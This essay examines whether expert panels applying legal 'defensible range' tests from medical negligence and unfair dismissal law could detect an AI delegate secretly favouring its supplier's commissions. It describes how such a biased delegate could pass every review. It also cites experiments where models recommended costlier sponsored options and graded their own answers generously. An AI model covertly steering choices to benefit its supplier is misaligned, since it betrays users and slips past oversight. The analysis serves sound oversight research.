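# The range of defensible choices as a limit on detecting a biased AI delegate

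## Why people would ask experts to check an AI that acts for them

An AI delegate is an AI agent that chooses or acts on behalf of a person, called the user. The supplier, which is the company that builds or runs the delegate, may profit more from some of the delegate's choices than from others. An agent takes a goal and works out the steps itself, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that searches booking sites, checks prices against what it has learned about the user's tastes, and pays with stored card details. Since early 2025, Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others have built agents into browsers and apps.

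British regulators expect people to hand over more of their affairs in this way. Karen Croxson of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer and competition regulator, said that future assistants may manage people's finances, compare services and complete transactions for them. She said this will happen only if consumers trust the systems to act in their interests, according to DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. The DRCF is a forum in which the CMA works with the regulators of finance, data protection and communications. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* outlines a joint statement that DRCF members published on 30 October 2026 about how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

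Suppose a tenant's contents insurance is about to lapse, and she asks an AI delegate to replace it. The delegate reads thirty quotes, weighs each premium against the excess (the part of any claim that the tenant pays herself), the exclusions and the insurer's record of paying out, and then buys a policy. The tenant sees a price and a policy number. She delegated the job because she did not want to read thirty policy documents, and without reading them she cannot easily tell whether the delegate chose well. Someone who knows insurance could, so she might want a panel of human experts, in this case perhaps experienced insurance brokers, to review the delegate's choices.

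Suppose one of the thirty insurers pays the supplier a commission for every customer. That insurer's policy is the affiliated option, the one from which the supplier gains most. A broker on the panel who looks at the tenant's new policy could ask whether the choice was competent, whether it was the best available, or whether the delegate made it for the tenant's sake.

Competence is the easiest of these to judge. A competent delegate reads the exclusions and does not buy a policy that leaves out the tenant's £2,000 bicycle. Courts apply a similar test to doctors and employers, whose decisions can be acceptable without being the best ones. The broker could call a policy the best available only after ranking all thirty for this tenant, which means estimating how likely she is to claim, for what, and how much a quick payout matters to her.

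Whether the delegate chose for the tenant's sake depends on what drove the choice. The question applies to software without a theory of machine motives, because a supplier can train or instruct the delegate so that the commission affects what it picks. The commission influenced the choice if the delegate would have chosen differently had a different insurer paid the commission and everything else stayed the same.

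The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A delegate might overestimate burglary in the tenant's street and buy a policy worth £20 less to her than the best one, without being influenced by any commission. A good broker could have made the same choice. Or the delegate might buy a policy because the insurer pays a commission, and that policy might happen to be the best one. The tenant loses nothing that year, but she has reason to worry about the next, when the commission may come from an insurer with a worse policy and the delegate will buy that policy instead.

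### Care and loyalty

Care is the skill and attention someone brings to a task done for another person. Loyalty is doing the task for that person's benefit rather than one's own or a third party's.

English law distinguishes the two in its treatment of fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who have undertaken to act for someone else. In *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, a 1996 Court of Appeal case, Lord Justice Millett wrote that "A servant who loyally does his incompetent best for his master is not unfaithful." Similarly, the delegate that overlooks the bicycle, with nobody gaining from the mistake, has failed only in care. The reverse case is more troubling for a panel, because experts looking for good work can miss the disloyalty of a servant who is very good at the job.

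The UK Supreme Court returned to Millett's account in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025) and held that a fiduciary "acts for and only for another". The court also said that loyalty does not require a perfect result, or one that suits everyone. A trustee who must choose between beneficiaries with competing claims stays loyal by deciding impartially and with no interest of his own. The court distinguished the trust that a principal places in a fiduciary from the trust that people place in a plumber to do the job properly, which does not require this strong form of loyalty.

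Genasci Smith and colleagues think the supplier of an AI delegate should owe its users a fiduciary's duty, at least in areas such as finance and health care, but they expect that imposing one would take legislation or regulation. Software cannot owe the duty, since it has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment, so they would place it on the companies that develop and deploy the agent. Whatever the law turns out to be, the distinction between care and loyalty is useful, because a panel that finds a choice competent has learned something about care but still has to find out about loyalty in some other way.

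### The supplier's interest and OpenAI's promise

The tenant has more reason to worry about loyalty when the supplier gains from one choice over another, as many suppliers do. OpenAI, for example, began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, first for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by 31 August advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers, and ads were available in more than 40 countries. The same document describes ChatGPT as a place where people frame a decision, set criteria, compare alternatives and move towards acting.

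Advertisers pay OpenAI by the thousand views or by the click. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. A second-price auction then selects among the eligible ads, weighting bids by relevance, and the runner-up's bid sets what the winner pays. By August most campaigns used per-click bidding or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. OpenAI therefore has a direct financial interest in what users do after reading an answer.

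OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, let approved advertisers promote insurance and some other financial products in the United States, case by case. The company has revised the policies seven times since March. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where people seek medical, legal or financial advice, though it still blocks them in conversations it classes as sensitive, such as those about a user's serious illness or financial hardship. The February launch post still says that ads cannot appear near "sensitive or regulated topics". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out this mismatch in August. It also cites a count by SE Ranking, a firm that sells ad tracking, that found ads on about 26% of 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July. An American tenant who asks the free version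 of ChatGPT about contents insurance could well see an insurer's ad under the reply.

OpenAI promises what it calls "answer independence", one of five advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published on 16 January 2026. OpenAI says there that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also promises to label ads and keep them separate from the answer.

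OpenAI's current help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the mechanism in more detail. Ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. According to AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, OpenAI's engineers gave the trade press a similar account, in which a language model called the orchestrator reads the conversation and picks the ad, separately from the system that writes the answer. The help page's short version of the principle omits the sentence about helpfulness, probably just for brevity, since the page links to the January text that still includes it. The omitted sentence promises more, however, because any bias would break a promise to optimise for the user, while a promise to keep ads from influencing answers rules out only one source of bias.

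The more specific promise covers paid ads, the companies that buy them, and the text of ChatGPT's answers. It does not mention other ways a supplier can gain from a user's choice. Genasci Smith and colleagues list referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue-sharing deals, and a supplier may also sell its own products. Their main example is Amazon, which launched an agent in April 2025 that buys from other shops for customers, and made it part of a broader shopping assistant in May 2026. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, or whether Amazon's advertising relationships affect the agent's choices.

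There is no good evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. According to PPC Land (2026), reports in December 2025 suggested that its models might give priority to sponsored content, and the company responded with the January principles. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the official documentation of several AI assistants and finds that most of it describes the same cautious approach, with labelled ads kept separate from the answer. The paper identifies no publicly documented system that openly auctions space inside the generated text. However, it is technically easy to make a model favour sponsors in its answers. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, re-examined in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), most of the 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator.

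Suppose ChatGPT recommends a particular insurer to the tenant and gives sensible reasons, such as a low excess, good cover for bicycles and quick payment. The tenant cannot tell from the answer whether the system has a commercial bias, because it could produce the same words with or without one. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that users would need access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning process to check whether the company had adjusted responses in favour of a product. Repeating the question on an ad-free plan would not help much, because a bias that came from training could appear on both plans.

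When a delegate acts for a user, she has even less to go on, because she may never see the options it rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent program that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper hotels that have better reviews. The guest has a room and no particular reason to complain. Each such loss is also likely to be small, so they doubt that lawsuits by individual users would keep suppliers honest. A panel of experts seems the natural answer to both difficulties, since its members can examine the rejected options and know enough to judge them.

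### Fifty decisions a year

In a simple example, a delegate makes 50 decisions a year for one user, such as choosing an insurance renewal, a phone contract, a hotel or a boiler repair. In each decision, the panel would accept five options. One is the best for the user, and the other four are worth £10, £20, £30 and £40 less to her, after converting price, quality and risk into pounds. The panel can tell that a respectable expert might have chosen any of the five, but it does not see these figures.

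One of the five is the affiliated option. It is equally likely to hold any rank, from the best to the one worth £40 less, and its rank in each decision is independent of its rank in the others. This is a mild assumption about the supplier, whose commissions could in practice come mostly from more expensive or poorer products, like the hotel in the example above. Because the affiliated option is always among the five that the panel accepts, the delegate can favour the supplier without ever buying anything that an expert would call a mistake.

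If experts can judge only whether each choice was acceptable, a delegate can repeatedly favour its supplier and still pass every review, as long as it picks options they accept. Such a review tests the delegate's care but not its loyalty to the user. To protect the user, someone must either limit the delegate's freedom to choose among acceptable options or remove the supplier's stake in the choice.

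## How medicine and employment law judge a choice without asking whether it was best

British judges have long had to decide whether a choice was acceptable when other competent people would have chosen differently. They do this when a patient sues a doctor for negligence and when a dismissed worker takes an employer to an employment tribunal. Two definitions follow from their approach, which is much the same in both fields. The defensible range is the set of options that at least one respectable body of professional opinion would accept in the case at hand. In range review, reviewers ask only whether a choice lies inside that range, not whether it was the best. Lawyers use neither phrase, but judges have settled what makes a body of opinion respectable and how small it can be.

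### Doctors and the responsible body of opinion

The medical test comes from a trial in February 1957. John Bolam had suffered fractures at Friern Hospital in London during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to set off a seizure. His doctor had used no muscle relaxant and almost no manual restraint, and had not warned him that bones sometimes break. *A responsible body of medical men*, an account by the doctors' defence organisation MDDUS, reports that experts at the trial described marked differences in practice. A distinguished psychiatrist who testified for Bolam thought it "foolhardy" to leave out the restraint and said he always warned his patients. Other witnesses thought the doctor had acted properly, and one said full details might drive a patient away.

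In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper. Nor is he negligent "merely because there is a body of opinion which takes a contrary view". The jury therefore did not have to decide which psychiatrists were right, and it found for the hospital. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the same rule to judges. A judge may find the patient's experts more convincing, but cannot find the doctor negligent for that reason if a respectable body of opinion supports what the doctor did.

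This left open whether judges had to accept whatever the doctor's experts said. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who had a cardiac arrest in hospital after repeated trouble with his breathing. A doctor admitted that she should have come when the nurses called her, but said she would not have put a tube down his windpipe even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether leaving him without one would itself have been negligent, and the experts disagreed. The trial judge, as a layman, saw some force in the argument that the hospital's experts were not being logical, but he declined to substitute his own view for theirs.

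According to the passage in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords held that a doctor can be liable despite supporting professional opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is "reasonable or responsible". Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech, said the judge must be satisfied that the experts had weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He cited a Hong Kong case in which a finance company's solicitors followed the usual local practice of paying over a mortgage loan on a promise that the security documents would be sent later. The borrower's solicitor disappeared with the money, and the court found the lender's solicitors negligent even though nearly all other solicitors there did the same.

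Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected judges to use this power very seldom, and the Bolitho family lost. Judges have since cited the case often but rarely rejected expert opinion. One exception is *Marriott v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1999), where the Court of Appeal allowed a trial judge to independently assess the risk of leaving a man with a head injury at home. Bolitho therefore lets judges reject an opinion that no sound reasoning supports, but gives them no way to rank the opinions that remain.

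A body of opinion can also be very small. Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien* summarises a 1995 Court of Appeal decision about a woman left in severe pain by a spinal operation. Her surgeon operated a second time to check whether something was pressing on a nerve root. The usual grounds were missing, since she had no pain running along the nerve, no neurological deficit and no abnormal imaging. Her experts called the operation unjustified. The surgeon's experts were spinal surgery specialists, a group of about eleven in a country with more than a thousand surgeons in the wider field.

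In *De Freitas v O'Brien and Connolly* (1995), the plaintiff argued that eleven surgeons in a thousand were too few to make up a responsible body of opinion. The court held that the group's standing and expertise matter, whatever its size. That is about 1%, but the percentage depends on who is counted. The heading of the case in Medical Law Reports lists among the issues whether spinal surgery had become a recognised sub-speciality with its own standards. If it had, the eleven were a large part of that sub-speciality.

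### What the patient hears about

The Bolam test no longer applies to a doctor's duty to advise patients. The Supreme Court departed from earlier authority on this point in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), as Tan (2024) explains in *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments*. A pregnant woman with diabetes faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention the risk, because she expected that the patient would then ask for a caesarean section, and she thought caesareans were not in mothers' interests. The shoulders did stick, and the baby was left with severe disabilities. The court found for the mother. Doctors must now tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, and about "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments".

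In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court returned to the medical profession the decision about which alternative treatments are reasonable. Neil McCulloch died of a cardiac arrest the day after he left a Scottish hospital, where doctors had suspected an inflammation of the sac around his heart. A cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen with him, because the diagnosis was unclear and he told her he was not in pain. An expert for the family said doctors usually prescribed them even without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. The health board's expert saw no benefit in them without pain, and some danger for a patient with a history of stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable, which was enough to defeat the claim under the Bolam test.

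Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows explained the rule with an example. Suppose there are ten possible treatments, each supported by a responsible body of opinion. The doctor judges that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of opinion supports that judgment too. She must describe all four to the patient, with their advantages and risks, as well as the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. She need not mention the other six, even if she knows that other responsible doctors would recommend one of them. The judges stressed that she may not simply present the treatment she prefers. But she still decides which of the defensible treatments the patient hears about, and another doctor could properly describe a different set to the same patient.

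The family's counsel argued that this would undermine the patient's right to choose, because what patients learn would depend on which doctor they happened to see. The court disagreed because, in its view, Montgomery had always separated the professional task of identifying suitable treatments from the duty to discuss them.

The case matters for people who hope to protect themselves from a biased AI delegate by asking it for a shortlist and making the final choice themselves. If respectable brokers would accept any of ten contents insurance policies for the tenant, a shortlist of four could include the affiliated policy and leave out the two that suit her best. A panel applying the McCulloch rule would pass the list as long as some respectable brokers might have drawn it up. When she picked from the four, any bias in the list would look like her own taste. Nobody in McCulloch suggested that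 the cardiologist stood to gain by not mentioning ibuprofen, so the judges had no reason to consider a professional who did.

### Employers and the band of reasonable responses

Under section 98 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employment tribunal hearing an unfair dismissal claim must decide whether the employer "acted reasonably or unreasonably" in treating the reason for the dismissal as sufficient. The courts interpreted an earlier version of this provision as not letting tribunal members apply their own view of the decision, though the wording appears to allow it. In *British Leyland v Swift* (1981), a tribunal had found a dismissal unfair because a reasonable employer would have chosen a lighter penalty. Lord Denning held that this was the wrong test. The dismissal was fair if a reasonable employer might have dismissed the man, even if another reasonable employer might have kept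 him on.

The standard statement of the rule came a year later, in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Iceland Frozen Foods Ltd v Jones* (1982). The company had dismissed a night-shift foreman who failed to operate the security system and took part in an attempted deception. The presiding judge was Mr Justice Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech in Bolitho fifteen years later as Lord Browne-Wilkinson. He said that tribunals should start from the words of the statute and consider whether the employer acted reasonably, not whether they themselves think the dismissal was fair. In many cases there is a "band of reasonable responses", and a dismissal inside the band is fair. Tribunal members must not substitute their own decision for the employer's. According to a summary of the case, they do this when they decide what they would have done in the employer's place.

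*Beedell v. West Ferry Printers Ltd* (2000), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, shows the effect clearly. A newspaper printing firm dismissed James Beedell, a union representative with a spotless record going back two decades, for fighting with a colleague. An employment tribunal heard his claims for breach of contract and unfair dismissal together over eight days. On the contract claim, the tribunal had to decide for itself whether his conduct justified dismissal without notice. It decided that it did not and awarded him £7,233.89. It rejected the unfair dismissal claim, to which the band applies. Adopting a phrase from an earlier case, it said "What the employer did is not what we would have done", but it could not call the employer's decision unreasonable.

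The appeal judges decided Beedell's case while the band was under challenge. Barnett (1999) describes how that challenge began in *Haddon v Van den Bergh Foods Ltd*. After 15 years' service, Mr Haddon received a good service award, and his employer told him to return after the ceremony for the last hour and a half of his shift. There was alcohol at the ceremony, and company rules barred anyone who had been drinking there from returning to work. He stayed away, and the company dismissed him for disobeying a reasonable instruction.

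The Employment Appeal Tribunal found this unfair. Its president, Mr Justice Morison, who was about to leave the post, used the case to attack the band itself. He called the phrase a "mantra" that had led tribunals to apply "what amounts to a perversity test", stepping in only if no sensible employer could have made the decision. He wanted them to apply the statute as written. He thought that members who uphold a complaint always replace the employer's judgment with their own, and that they have a duty to do so where appropriate. McMullen and Falconer write that his judgment "threw the law into confusion". Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, welcomed the ruling in its note *Haddon v Van Den Burgh Foods Limited* as probably the most important on unfair dismissal since 1987.

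The challenge to the band lasted less than a year. On 31 July 2000 the Court of Appeal decided *Foley v Post Office* together with the case of Mr Madden, a senior bank employee. Thompsons' *Midland Bank Plc v Madden* records that the bank dismissed him, despite a clean record, after concluding that he had taken part in the theft of three debit cards. A tribunal thought that the bank had not investigated properly. The Court of Appeal found for both employers and restored the band. It said that tribunals had followed the earlier rulings almost every day for nearly 20 years, and that Parliament had amended other parts of the law on dismissal without changing this one. A case summary by Old Square Chambers calls *Haddon* an "unwarranted departure from binding authority".

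Later courts applied the band to the employer's investigation as well as to the decision to dismiss, so employers also have latitude in how much they find out before acting. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v. Pryke* (2006), Tesco had dismissed a lorry driver of 15 years' service after his lorry tipped over at a roundabout. He said the depot had loaded it badly. An employment tribunal called Tesco's inquiries into the loading "fundamentally flawed" and ordered the company to take him back. The Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case to a new tribunal because the first had relied on its own idea of a reasonable investigation.

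Morison's complaint about perversity deserves more credit than it got. The Employment Appeal Tribunal in Beedell insisted that the band is not a perversity test, and that a worker can win without showing that no reasonable employer would have dismissed him. That is hard to reconcile with Lord Denning's words, because if a dismissal is fair whenever a reasonable employer might have made it, it is unfair only when no reasonable employer would have. The tribunal's comparison of the band to the Bolam test is more convincing. A reasonable employer who would have dismissed the worker plays the same role as a responsible body of doctors who would have given the treatment.

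Medical negligence and unfair dismissal claims differ in the proof they require. A doctor who relies on the Bolam test has to produce experts, and the patient's lawyers can cross-examine them about who else shares their opinion. An employer does not have to call other employers or show what they do in similar cases. The tribunal acts as an "industrial jury" and decides for itself what a reasonable employer might have done. Critics object that nobody has to prove what falls within the band of reasonable responses, so neither side can properly challenge it. Tribunal members are also supposed to set aside their own views, yet they have little else to go on when deciding what a reasonable employer would do. Tribunals used to include lay members with experience from both sides of the workplace, which was one answer to this objection, but since 2012 a judge has usually heard unfair dismissal claims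 alone.

A panel that reviews an AI delegate could follow either model. If its members must point to real brokers who recommend such a policy to similar tenants, they will probably accept fewer policies than if they only have to imagine a reasonable broker who might.

### Why judges defer, and what critics reply

The best-known reason for deference is that judges do not know enough. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said in Bolitho that a judge cannot normally assess medical risks and benefits without expert evidence. Critics reply that deference lets a profession set its own standards, and that a doctor may need only one or two colleagues to defend the treatment under oath. Lord Woolf, then Lord Chief Justice, said in a 2001 lecture that the courts had been too deferential to doctors. Baroness Finlay, a professor of palliative medicine, defended the test in the House of Lords in 2005, arguing that it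 reflects a standard the profession accepts as good, not the lowest common denominator.

Whoever is right about doctors, experienced brokers know insurance, so a judge's lack of expertise is no reason for a panel of them to check only whether a choice falls within the defensible range. If the panel cannot name the best policy, it must be because experts disagree, and how much they disagree has to be measured.

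In Beedell, the Employment Appeal Tribunal observed that one panel of reasonable tribunal members might decide that they would have dismissed a worker, while another equally reasonable panel might decide that they would not. If the members' own opinion settled the matter, the result would depend on which panel heard the case. This is a good argument, and it applies to brokers as much as to tribunal members. But the band does not remove the variation, because a worker's fate now depends on whether the employer is strict or lenient, and a strict employer wins before either panel. The GMB, the union that backed Mr Haddon, campaigned against the band in the 1990s because it saw the test as weighted against workers.

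In McCulloch the court was more concerned with the professional's position. Doctors need to know in advance what the law requires of them, and they cannot foresee how a judge will weigh competing experts years later, with hindsight. The judges feared that doctors would protect themselves by describing every conceivable treatment and that patients would understand less as a result. They also thought it wrong to make a doctor present an option that she considers unsuitable. The family answered some of these concerns by pointing out that a doctor who describes a treatment does not have to provide it, and that a patient who wants it can go to another doctor.

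These worries matter less when the professional is software. An AI delegate can record all thirty policies and why it rejected twenty-nine of them with almost no extra work. The tenant would not want to read that record, just as a patient does not want a lecture on ten treatments, but a panel could read it for her.

### How wide the range is, and what a pass certifies

The definition of the defensible range can now take an exact form. Suppose that there are *k* respectable bodies of opinion on a decision, and let *A*₁ be the set of options that the first would accept, *A*₂ the set that the second would accept, and so on. The defensible range *D* is the union of these sets:

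*D* = *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₖ

A body of opinion is respectable if the people who hold it are competent in the field, as in De Freitas, and if their reasoning withstands the scrutiny Bolitho allows. In range review, a choice passes if it belongs to *D*, and it fails only if every respectable body would reject it.

Suppose brokers fall into three schools. Those who care most about price would accept policies A, B and C for the tenant, those who care most about a low excess would accept C and D, and those who look first at the insurer's record of paying claims would accept D and E. All five policies are in the defensible range because each is accepted by at least one school. If a policy needed the support of two schools, only C and D would pass, and if it needed all three, none would. If E is the affiliated policy, it passes because one school accepts it, even though the other two would advise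 the tenant against it.

A new respectable school can therefore widen the range but never narrow it. If schools differ only in how strict they are, the range is whatever the most permissive school allows. The range is wider than any single school would allow when schools care about different things, as these brokers do. De Freitas adds that the school that lets an option in may have very few members.

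Range review also doesn't require anyone to stay with one school. A delegate could reason like the price school in March and the claims-record school in April, and pass both times. Employment law has a limited check on such inconsistency, since a dismissal can be unfair if the employer treated a comparable case more leniently. Beedell relied on this check because, after a fight in 1991, his firm had dismissed only the aggressor and given the other man a written warning. The tribunal decided that the 1991 fight and his own case were not truly comparable. The check is weaker still after *Securicor Ltd v Smith* (1989), which the Employment Appeal Tribunal discussed in its judgment on Beedell's case. Two security guards had broken the same rule while moving cash, and Securicor dismissed one but gave the other a final warning. A tribunal saw practically no difference in their guilt, but the Court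 of Appeal overruled the tribunal for substituting its own view.

If a choice passes the test, at least one respectable body of opinion would accept it. The test is useful because it rules out the policy that excludes the tenant's bicycle. But most experts might have chosen differently, and a better choice might have been available. The person who made the choice may also have had different reasons from those a respectable expert would give. In De Freitas, the trial judge found that the surgeon had deliberately falsified his notes of the operation and lied under oath. According to Casemine, the Court of Appeal took this seriously but held that it did not decide the question of negligence, which depended on whether responsible surgeons would have operated and not on whether this surgeon was honest.

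Employment law does look into motives, but it does so before applying the band. The employer must first show the real reason for the dismissal, meaning the facts or beliefs that caused it. Beedell said his employer had really dismissed him for his union work. If the tribunal had agreed, the dismissal would have been automatically unfair, no matter how many reasonable employers would have dismissed a man for fighting. The tribunal heard the evidence and rejected his account before turning to the band. Courts likewise have separate and stricter rules for people such as trustees who stand to gain from their own decisions. A panel of brokers that checks only whether the tenant's policy was defensible leaves out the inquiry into motive that came first in Beedell's hearing.

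## Why experts agree on a range of choices but not on the best one

Brokers who accept several policies for the tenant may not agree on the best one because their judgments are noisy, they lack information about her, they value different things, or the policies are equally good. An observer would see a spread of opinion in each case, but the reason for it determines whether more work could reduce the spread and whether the tenant loses anything when the delegate picks the affiliated policy.

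### Noise, missing information, values and ties

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, define noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman distinguishes it from bias, which is the average error. Brokers are biased if they all overestimate the risk of burglary, and noisy if some overestimate it and others underestimate it. If a broker recommends policy C for the tenant, then recommends D a month later when the same file comes back under another name, the difference is noise because nothing about the case has changed.

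Two brokers may disagree because the file is missing information. It might list a tenant's £2,000 bicycle but not where she keeps it. One broker assumes that she locks it up outside the station and recommends cover for theft away from home. The other assumes that it stays in her flat and recommends a cheaper policy. If they agree once somebody tells them where she keeps it, the missing information caused their disagreement.

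Brokers with different values still disagree when the file is complete, and each repeats their own answer when asked again a month later. For example, one thinks saving £30 a year is worth a slower payout, and another does not. Both may predict the same premiums, claims and delays for every policy. The panel can find out whether different values explain the disagreement by asking the brokers what they want the policy to achieve.

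In the simplest tie, one insurer sells the same policy at the same price under two brand names. In *The possibility of parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can also have no winner because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

Chang's example in *Hard Choices* is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You try both and find neither better. Then you add whipped cream, which improves the pie, and you may still find it neither better nor worse than the sorbet. In that case the plain pie and the sorbet were not equally good, because any improvement would then have made the pie better than the sorbet. Chang says you don't lack information either, because you are the authority on how things taste to you.

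The last step of her case, that such options can still be compared, is disputed. In one argument, she starts with an option that is clearly worse than its rival and improves it little by little, assuming that no single small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this is most plausibly a version of the old puzzle about the heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it from being a heap. The dispute matters little for a panel of brokers, because neither of two policies is the best if they are on a par or if they cannot be compared at all.

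The whipped cream example is still useful as a test. If a broker calls two policies equal, the panel can take £5 off the price of one and ask again. A broker who thought them equal should now prefer the cheaper one. If she still has no preference, the policies may be on a par, or she may be unable to estimate their value to within £5. Chang's appeal to personal authority does not rule out the second explanation, because a broker is not an authority on how likely the tenant is to lose her bicycle.

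### How far experts disagree in practice

The largest recent measurement comes from medicine. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions, and physicians graded many of the answers as meeting or not meeting a set criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. If two physicians had given passes at random at the overall rate of 77%, they would have split on about 35% of cases, so the real physicians agreed more often than chance would produce.

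Little of this disagreement came from some graders being harsher than others. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the grades, and differences between criteria for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise specific to the case or the occasion. That overstates the noise, because their model has no separate term for the answer being graded, and some answers met a criterion that others missed. As a rough correction, if two graders disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same answer therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance.

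Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. They split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all the grades were passes, and on 38.5% of cases where fewer than half the grades were passes. This is partly arithmetic, since an even mix of passes and fails is itself a disagreement. The pattern was weaker but still present when Borgohain and Mariathas measured a case's quality without using its own grades.

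These figures are better evidence of where the defensible range ends than of how physicians would rank the options within it. A physician who passes two answers has not said which is better, though she might have been able to if asked. But disagreement about where the range ends does widen it, because an option needs the support of only one respectable body of opinion. When one physician passes an answer and another fails it, a reviewer has to decide whether the pass reflects a minority school of thought or a mistake. The grades alone cannot settle this when there are only two graders, as in 94% of the cases.

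Physicians disagree about how to mark answers even when they have a model answer in front of them. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians to mark AI models' answers to questions from a German medical revision collection. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark about 84% of the time. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. The physicians agreed much less about which questions were hard.

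The same study tested nine AI models as graders. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority view almost as closely as a physician agreed with the majority of the other nine physicians (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71). But physicians declined to judge more often as questions got harder, from a median of 2.7% of answers in the easiest group to 13.7% in the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never declined. An AI reviewer like this would give a verdict on the tenant's policy even when a good broker would say she did not know.

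Four of the five models that marked their own answers also marked them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated models did. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, looked for the same favouritism in three larger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. They found no systematic sign of it, but the three models disagreed with one another. Physicians gave matching scores on 67% to 95% of responses, depending on the task, and no model reached the physicians' level on all five tasks. On the task that was hardest to score, which used a 19-point scale, Gemini matched the physicians' scores 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 matched them no more than 30% of the time.

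Buckley and colleagues then trained a smaller model on a few scored cases from each task, and it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with one another on three of the five. They suggest that researchers could use a different panel's preferences instead, such as those of specialists rather than generalists. This method extends a panel's judgment to more cases with little extra scoring, but training a model to copy the price school among brokers would not show whether the price school is right.

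Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, separate two types of disagreement. If two clinicians disagree about whether a medical note preserves the instruction to seek emergency care, one of them has made an error and a third can settle it. But clinicians can defensibly differ on whether the note is complete enough. On questions like that, the most anyone can claim for an AI judge is that it falls within the range of clinicians' judgments. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that a report on the judge should show where in the range it falls, which range review leaves out.

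The best-known older figures come from insurance. Kahneman describes the method in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). An insurer's underwriters each price the same case. The researchers then pick two underwriters at random and divide the difference between their premiums by the average. Premiums of £145 and £255, for example, differ by 55%. According to *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, 55% was the median difference among the underwriters, and the firm's claims adjusters differed by 43% on identical claims. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much they expected experts to differ, the median answer was 10%. The executives presumably guessed low because they saw only one price per customer and had no reason to ask for a second.

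In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 US federal judges passed sentence on paper in a set of 20 real cases that represented the usual work of their courts. In the first case, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine. At least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six gave 5 years or less, so the range is still wide without the extremes. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. Partridge and Eldridge concluded that "absence of consensus is the norm". The judges never met the defendants, and parole would have reduced the differences in time served, but the disagreement is too large for either to fully explain.

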